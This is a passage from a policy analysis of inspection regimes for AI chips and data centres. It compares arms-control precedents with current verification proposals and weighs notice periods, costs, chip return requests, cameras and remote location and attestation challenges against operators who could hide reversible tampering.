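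The New START rule is a precedent for the freeze on chip maintenance suggested earlier, but an AI agreement would have to state the freeze explicitly. Under the IAEA's early rules, for example, inspectors may not direct a plant's staff to perform any particular operation. Under a similar rule, an AI inspector could not order a freeze on arrival unless the agreement provided for it.

### Managed access

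Under *managed access*, the host may restrict what inspectors see, as long as they can still check what they came to check. The Additional Protocol allows this to protect safety, trade secrets and knowledge that would help others build weapons. The chemical weapons rules list possible measures, including removing sensitive papers, covering displays and logging off computers. The host can also let inspectors choose a set number of rooms at random instead of opening all of them.

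Choosing rooms at random also works well in data centres, because an operator that does not know which rooms the inspector will pick cannot concentrate its restoration crew there. Logging off computers is riskier. Some changes exist only in a machine's working memory and vanish when it restarts, so an operator could destroy the evidence by following the rules. An agreement on AI chips would have to specify which machines must stay on and let the operator protect its secrets in other ways, such as covering screens or limiting the inspector to agreed instruments.

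Negotiations over managed access can also take far longer than the notice period. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities* includes a visit to the heavy-water plant at Arak. Some reactors need heavy water to run on natural uranium. Iran agreed to managed access on 11 November 2013, and the inspectors went in on 8 December, 27 days later. A chemical works of that size cannot be removed in 27 days, but the operator in the example could have restored its chips in one day. The parties therefore need to settle the limits on access for each data centre before the first inspection, as the Hexapartite project did for cascade halls.

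### Refusal

Even when an inspection would certainly expose a violation, the operator can refuse to let inspectors in. Rosenthal and colleagues describe an instance from the IAEA's investigation of suspected enrichment sites in Iran in the early 2000s, when Iran refused to let inspectors take samples until it had dismantled equipment at one site and renovated another. The agency still found particles of enriched uranium during its investigation, which called Iran's declarations into question. The same delay could have been enough to hide a violation that leaves no trace.

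In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a *special inspection* of two North Korean sites that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors later returned for some years, but according to the IAEA's September 2022 report, quoted by Hiroshima for Peace, the agency had had no access to any site there since April 2009. It was monitoring the programme by satellite and could not confirm what was happening at the facilities.

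Refusal weakens deterrence if its penalty is lower than the penalty for a discovered violation. Suppose the penalty for a discovered violation is four times what the operator gains from it, but the penalty for refusing entry only equals the gain. An operator in violation will then refuse every inspection and face only the lower penalty. The deterrence threshold rises from 20% to 50%, and the inspector needs 8.3 visits a year at a constant hazard rate instead of 2.7. Penalizing refusal at least as heavily as a proven violation prevents this. Honest operators would need a narrow exception for emergencies such as a fire, with cameras or a guard at the door until the inspectors can enter.

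### Rights that nobody uses

The Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection is, on paper, among the strongest inspection rights in any treaty. The convention's executive council can stop one only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. No state demanded one in the convention's first 25 years, from 1997 to 2022, even though governments repeatedly accused each other of violations.

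Demanding an inspection amounts to a public accusation. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and may face a demand in return. It may also have to reveal the source of its suspicions. The host can have up to 120 hours to clean up, so there is a real chance that inspectors will find nothing even when the accusation is true.

A potential violator can use this history to estimate how likely others are to demand an inspection. Suppose a government starts with no idea how often others would act on a suspicion, treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and then sees ten suspicions pass without a demand. By Laplace's rule of succession, it should put the chance of a demand in the eleventh case at 1 in 12, or about 8%. That is below even a 20% deterrence threshold, before allowing for the chance that the inspectors find nothing. The right to demand an inspection may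 still deter violations too blatant for others to ignore, and this may partly explain why there have been no demands, but the absence of demands alone can't show whether it does.

Unlike challenge inspections, routine short-notice inspections do not imply an accusation. The United States and Russia carried out more than 300 inspections under New START before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. Iran had no grounds to treat the visit to Fordow as an insult, since inspectors went there regularly. An AI agreement could keep challenge inspections in use by requiring every party to request a few each year. A party that suspected nobody would let a lottery pick the site. The host would not know whether a visit came from suspicion or from the lottery, and the inspectors would get regular practice at entering quickly.

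## Short-notice inspection of AI data centres: proposals, costs and substitutes

Researchers who propose inspections of AI data centres have written more about what inspectors should check than about when they should visit. Ansari rates periodic or surprise visits as feasible today, though labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring, but does not specify how often they should happen or how much notice operators should get. The rating probably fits ordinary visits better than visits meant to catch a deceptive operator. Ansari also cites an auditing framework by Brundage and colleagues, who consider its highest level not yet feasible. That level includes short-notice visits and destructive tests of sample hardware.

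### Timing and notice in current proposals

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe an inspection in more detail. They write mainly for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, which needs to know whether exported chips are still at the approved site. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The company uploads its export licence, serial numbers, rack map and shipping records, and names the staff who will accompany the inspectors.
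2. The inspectors count the chips and check the serial numbers of a random sample.
3. They photograph the equipment and the inventory records and upload the pictures to a BIS database.
4. They report any discrepancies, which may lead to another visit or affect the renewal of the licence.

Visits can be scheduled or unannounced, depending on the company's risk level and record, but Avellar and Grunewald set no frequency or notice period. An operator who has to upload documents and name escorts before a visit will know it is coming, so unannounced visits would require the operator to keep these documents up to date all year. That would also give inspectors a list to sample from, which they may otherwise lack. BIS has records of what companies have shipped to a site, but only one class of approved data centres has to keep inventory logs.

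In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. To guard against such staging, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check people's credentials against a list they already hold, look for tampered labels and confirm that the machines work.

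Scher and Thiergart would also have inspectors look for a random sample of the declared chips. They would add cameras and perimeter controls if routine visits were too infrequent to reveal that somebody had moved and used chips. Baker and colleagues describe six main layers of verification, which are security features in the chips, taps on the network, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. None of these is an inspection visit. Timing matters less for layers that work all year, such as network taps, because an operator cannot wait for the monitoring to end.

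The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would permanently place inspectors, tamper-proof cameras or other monitoring in every declared site with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. As a precedent, the paper cites the US nuclear regulator, which places two resident inspectors in each commercial nuclear power plant. Resident inspectors can carry out checks with almost no notice because they are already on site.

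| Proposal | Timing or frequency | Notice | Measure against restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari | Periodic or surprise | Not set | Chips that keep evidence of tampering |
| Avellar and Grunewald, site visits | Scheduled or unannounced, by risk | Not set | None described |
| Avellar and Grunewald, chip returns | Random | 24 to 48 hours | None for a change undone before shipping |
| Draft treaty, declared sites | Continuous | None | Continuous monitoring |
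| Draft treaty, suspected sites | At most 20 a year in each country | Up to 24 hours | Officials watch who and what leaves |

Suspected sites may get more than 24 hours' notice. Under the draft treaty's dispute procedure, a country with a concern first notifies the suspected country, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself. The accuser can then request a challenge inspection. A country can also request one directly, and it should do so if it suspects reversible tampering, because an operator that needs a day to restore its chips could finish well within the five days.

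With a limit of 20 challenge inspections a year, operators could again count visits to predict when none would come. If inspectors had used all 20 in a country by October, an operator there could start tampering without fear of another until January. The treaty's Executive Council can raise the limit only by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China.

The drafters also suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any declared site from an international airport within 12 hours. In the example of the 50,000-chip data centre, an operator alerted when the inspectors landed could restore 2,400 of its 4,800 modified chips during a 12-hour journey. The permanent presence on site therefore protects far better than the right of access.

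### The Chip Security Act and the export-control budget

The Chip Security Act, the US bill against chip smuggling, might never lead to an inspection. Rehman points out that its "periodic" audits are one of about four options, and the Commerce Department could choose any one of them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists two alternatives, the companies' own statements and signals that reveal a chip's location.

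The deadlines are also long. Under the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026, the department would have one year to require some security mechanism on exported chips, two years to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more years to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic mechanisms might arrive in December 2027 and the stronger ones at the end of 2030.

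The same version would require reports to BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still in a permitted place, including when there is evidence of tampering. But the rule must allow "reasonable time for persons to verify or repair" the mechanism. Operators who had tampered with the mechanism could use that time to restore it, much as they would use notice of an inspection. The department could close this gap by requiring an immediate report and allowing time for repairs afterwards.

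The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. The House committee had voted for it unanimously, according to Avellar and Grunewald. By mid-November, it was one of three chip bills that lawmakers were considering for the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for a set of chip bills on 3 December. A day later, Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that Scott's approval had been the last one needed to attach three of them to the defence bill. The Chip Security Act was probably one of the three, but Congress had not yet released the text.

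BIS would have to enforce such a law with limited means. As of July 2026, the Trump administration had requested $450 million for the whole bureau for the 2027 fiscal year, and Avellar and Grunewald think this would not fully close its resource gap. They would therefore reserve site visits for high-risk exports and let accredited private auditors do some of the work. No accreditation system exists yet, but if one is set up, the bureau should still choose the dates, since a contractor could be tempted to skip visits.

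### What visits cost the inspector

Random dates make staffing expensive because teams must be on call even on days with no visits. Suppose an inspector covers 20 data centres, each with a 1-in-120 chance of a visit on any day, and a visit takes one team one day. On 85% of days, no site is due a visit, but on about four days a year at least two are. With two teams on call, the inspector would have too few only about once in five years, but each team would make just 30 visits a year.

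If each team has four people and each person costs $225,000 a year, keeping both teams on call would cost $1.8 million a year, or $90,000 per data centre. If each visit costs $40,000 for travel, equipment and paperwork, plus $100 for each chip check, sixty visits with 500 checks each would cost another $5.4 million. These prices are illustrative assumptions, like those in the rest of this comparison. The total of $7.2 million would be 1.6% of the budget requested for BIS.

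Two resident inspectors at each of the 20 sites would cost $9 million a year at the same salaries, only a quarter more. They would not need short-notice visas and could check 50 chips at random times every week or two, far more often than a travelling team. But two people cannot watch 50,000 chips around the clock, and staff could learn their habits, so resident inspectors would still need to work random hours and be replaced regularly. Travelling teams make more sense for small sites. The draft treaty would let its technical body order countries to move their chips into fewer buildings, which would reduce the number of small sites.

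Most visits will find nothing. If one of the 20 operators committed a 30-day violation every year, the inspector would catch a violation about once every four and a half years, at a cost of more than $32 million per discovery. A finance ministry might cut the programme because of that figure, although it does not account for the violations that the visits deterred.

### What visits cost the operator

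If inspectors may arrive at any hour, an operator needs cleared escorts on every shift. It also loses computing time while inspectors handle the machines. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,250 each, according to the draft treaty's notes. At that price, 50,000 chips are worth about $1.6 billion. If a chip lasts four years, each hour it sits idle costs about $0.89, not counting lost profit.

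Inspectors can reduce idle time by checking all the chips in a few servers, but the savings may not justify the lower chance of detecting tampering. If each server has eight chips and stands idle for two hours during a check, checking one chip in each of 500 servers uses 8,000 chip-hours, which costs the operator about $7,100. Checking every chip in 62 servers costs about $900. In the earlier example with 25 fully modified servers, the wider sample costs about $6,200 more but has an 88% chance of finding one, compared with 22% for the narrower sample.

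Interrupting a job can cost more than leaving machines idle, because thousands of chips in a large training run constantly exchange results, and removing one server may stop them all. If a job on 10,000 chips stops for an hour, the operator loses about $8,900. Saving the job's progress first would limit the loss, but the time it takes would give the operator notice. The inspector could allow the save while keeping staff away from the machines and blocking any other commands.

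The loss of secrets is the hardest drawback of inspections to quantify. Rack maps and photographs show how an operator builds its systems, and a database that holds them for many companies would attract spies. Checks on a chip's code or memory might also expose the data of customers who never agreed to an inspection. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could compromise sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power.

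Managed access can limit what inspectors see. The draft treaty goes further by allowing more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. This would make the treaty easier for governments to accept, but the sites with the least physical access could include military data centres, where a violation might matter most.

### Shorter notice, more visits or more chips

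An inspector with extra money can spend it on shorter notice, more visits or checking more chips. Under a constant hazard rate, the chance of detection is 1 − exp(−*q* × *k* × *E*/360), where *q* is the chance that a visit finds the violation and *E* is the exposure window. More visits raise *k*, and checking more chips raises *q*. Shorter notice raises *q* and slightly widens *E*.

Suppose the inspector gives 23 hours' notice, makes three visits a year and checks 500 chips each time. With the prices above, an extra $90,000 a year would pay for 300 more checks per visit, for a fourth visit, or for the site's share of the teams on call, which would cut the notice to 12 hours. The results depend on how long the operator really needs to restore its 4,800 chips:

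| Use of the extra $90,000 | Chance of detection if restoration takes 24 hours | If it takes 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 0% |
| 300 more checks per visit | 20.7% | 0% |
| A fourth visit | 24.4% | 0% |
| 12 hours' notice instead of 23 | 21.8% | about 22% |

A fourth visit is the best use of money if the inspector is sure that restoration takes 24 hours. But if there is more than about an 11% chance that the operator can finish within 23 hours, shorter notice is better. Few inspectors could be that sure, so money should usually go first to making the notice safely shorter than the restoration time.

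When notice is short enough, money is better spent on more visits than on more checks per visit. At 12 hours' notice, $270,000 pays for either three visits with 500 checks each, which have a 21.8% chance of catching the violation, or six visits with 50 checks each, which have a 36.2% chance. More visits need not take much more of the inspectors' time. In Boyer and colleagues' plans for inspecting a centrifuge plant, raising the number of random visits from 6 to 18 a year increased the time on site only from 30 days to 36, because each visit was shorter.

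If the operator modifies only a few chips, however, fifty checks would usually miss them, so the inspector has to decide how small a violation is worth the cost of finding.

### Chips sent back on request

Avellar and Grunewald propose a way to test chips without visiting the data centres that hold them. BIS would keep a register of exported chips and their owners, draw serial numbers at random, and ask the owners to send in those chips. Owners would have 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, using an established carrier such as FedEx or DHL. Staff there would check the chips and return them. A missing or late chip, or one with signs of tampering, would lead to an investigation or a site visit.

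The requests should disrupt data centres very little, because operators already replace faulty chips. A study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications found that staff physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year. BIS could lend the owner a chip while it examined the original. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of smuggling, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

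The burden grows as the bureau tries to detect smaller amounts of smuggling. At the replacement rate in the study, a data centre with 50,000 chips would replace about 225 a year anyway. If its owner had smuggled 4,800 chips abroad, 23 requests would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them, and would add about a tenth to the usual replacements. If only 200 chips were missing, the same chance would take about 570 requests, or two and a half times the usual number of replacements.

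A deadline of a day or two works well for checking where a chip is. An owner who has sold a chip to a buyer in another country would have to get it back and ship it from the right place in that time, and the buyer may not cooperate.

Against reversible tampering, however, a return request is weaker than a visit with the same notice. Before a visit, the operator does not know which chips the inspector will pick, so it has to restore all 4,800, which takes 24 hours in the example. A return request lists the chips, so even if all 23 were modified, the crew could restore them in seven minutes and leave the rest as they were. No courier could meet a deadline short enough to catch the change, because it would have to be shorter than the time needed to restore a single chip.

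The requests would not even interrupt the illicit use of the other chips. They could still reveal tampering that leaves a lasting trace, since a laboratory can examine a returned chip more closely than an inspector can in a server room. To detect reversible changes, someone would have to seal the chosen chips before the operator could touch them. A resident inspector could do that within minutes of receiving the serial numbers.

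### Video calls and permanent cameras

An auditor can inspect a server room by video call instead of travelling to it. In the walkthroughs that Avellar and Grunewald describe, an employee carries a camera through the building while the auditor gives directions, such as turning to a certain rack, opening a server or showing a serial number. Because AI can now generate false video in real time, the auditor also asks the employee to do things that nobody could have prepared for, such as holding up a code issued during the call. The camera adds signed records of the time and place.

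Avellar and Grunewald propose that the company connect "on the scheduled day", which would lose the advantage of speed. Kitchens in Arizona tidied up before their video inspections, and data centres could be expected to prepare in the same way. An inspector could instead call without warning and require an answer within ten minutes. A crew that restores 200 chips an hour could restore 33 of the 4,800 in that time.

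But the auditor sees only what the camera faces. Other employees could restore chips in the next room during the call, and the one holding the camera could walk slowly to give them time. Video can show a broken seal or a missing server, but it cannot distinguish modified code from approved code. Filming the operator's status screens does not solve this, because the operator controls what they display.

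With fixed cameras, inspectors can see the chips without waiting for anyone to walk to them. Avellar and Grunewald propose placing each camera in view of another, so that anyone tampering with it would be recorded, and giving each a cryptographic identity to prove where its pictures came from. They also suggest adding laser scanners like those in a nuclear monitoring system, which detect movement around guarded items, so that an intruder would have to deceive several kinds of sensor at once. The IAEA's tamper-proof cameras are not on the market. The best commercial model that Avellar and Grunewald found has secure identity features, but they could not confirm that it records time and place.

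Fixed cameras can record a crew opening thousands of machines, but they too miss changes made from a keyboard, and they cover only places the inspector knows about. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the IAEA's early inspections, which concentrated on known facilities, failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s.

### Remote challenges to the chip

The fastest check does not involve the operator's staff. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Light covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of 4 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 600 km from the server.

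Avellar and Grunewald report that researchers have built a rough version for the H100 and that Nvidia is developing its own. Nvidia's trade association called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America reports that Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, that the company could implement them.

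Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chips' software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari relies on the same earlier study by Brass and Aarne but estimates less than $1 million for setup and maintenance over several years. Even the higher estimate is modest for a system that could cover exported chips in many countries.

The test has several weaknesses. An operator can delay the replies so that the timings are consistent with almost any location. An operator can also use unusually fast private lines to make a distant chip look closer to a tester who assumes ordinary internet speeds. Someone who takes over one of the servers can falsify the timings. Scher and Thiergart regard theft of the secret key as the main danger, because another machine could then answer for the chip. The test also cannot locate chips stored in a warehouse, because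 they cannot reply.

The operator also should not control when the test happens. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, BIS periodically asks exporters or users to start the test, which lets a dishonest user restore a chip first. If the server sent the challenge itself at a random moment and counted a late reply as a failure, the operator would have only a fraction of a second's notice.

A location test cannot show whether somebody has modified the chip. To show that, the reply must include a report on the code the chip is running. Ansari notes that the H100 can already check the manufacturer's signature on its firmware and produce signed reports for an outside party. Challenges that require such a report might catch changes that an operator can undo in ten minutes, which even an unannounced visit would miss. But the H100's security features are meant to protect customers who share a cloud computer,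 and they do not protect the chip from a physical attack by its owner. If the tampering reaches the part of the chip that writes the report, the report will falsely show that the chip is unmodified.

More frequent challenges cannot fix this, because an operator who can forge one reply can probably forge them all. By contrast, if a visit misses a violation by bad luck, a later visit may catch it. If there is a 40% chance that the operator has learned to forge replies, even thousands of challenges have at most a 60% chance of revealing the violation. Adding three random visits a year, with inspectors able to recognise the change each time, raises this to about 69%.

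Avellar and Grunewald suggest testing chips remotely first and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. That saves travel, but an operator who can forge the test replies would never trigger a visit. Inspectors should therefore visit some data centres at random, even those whose chips pass every remote test.
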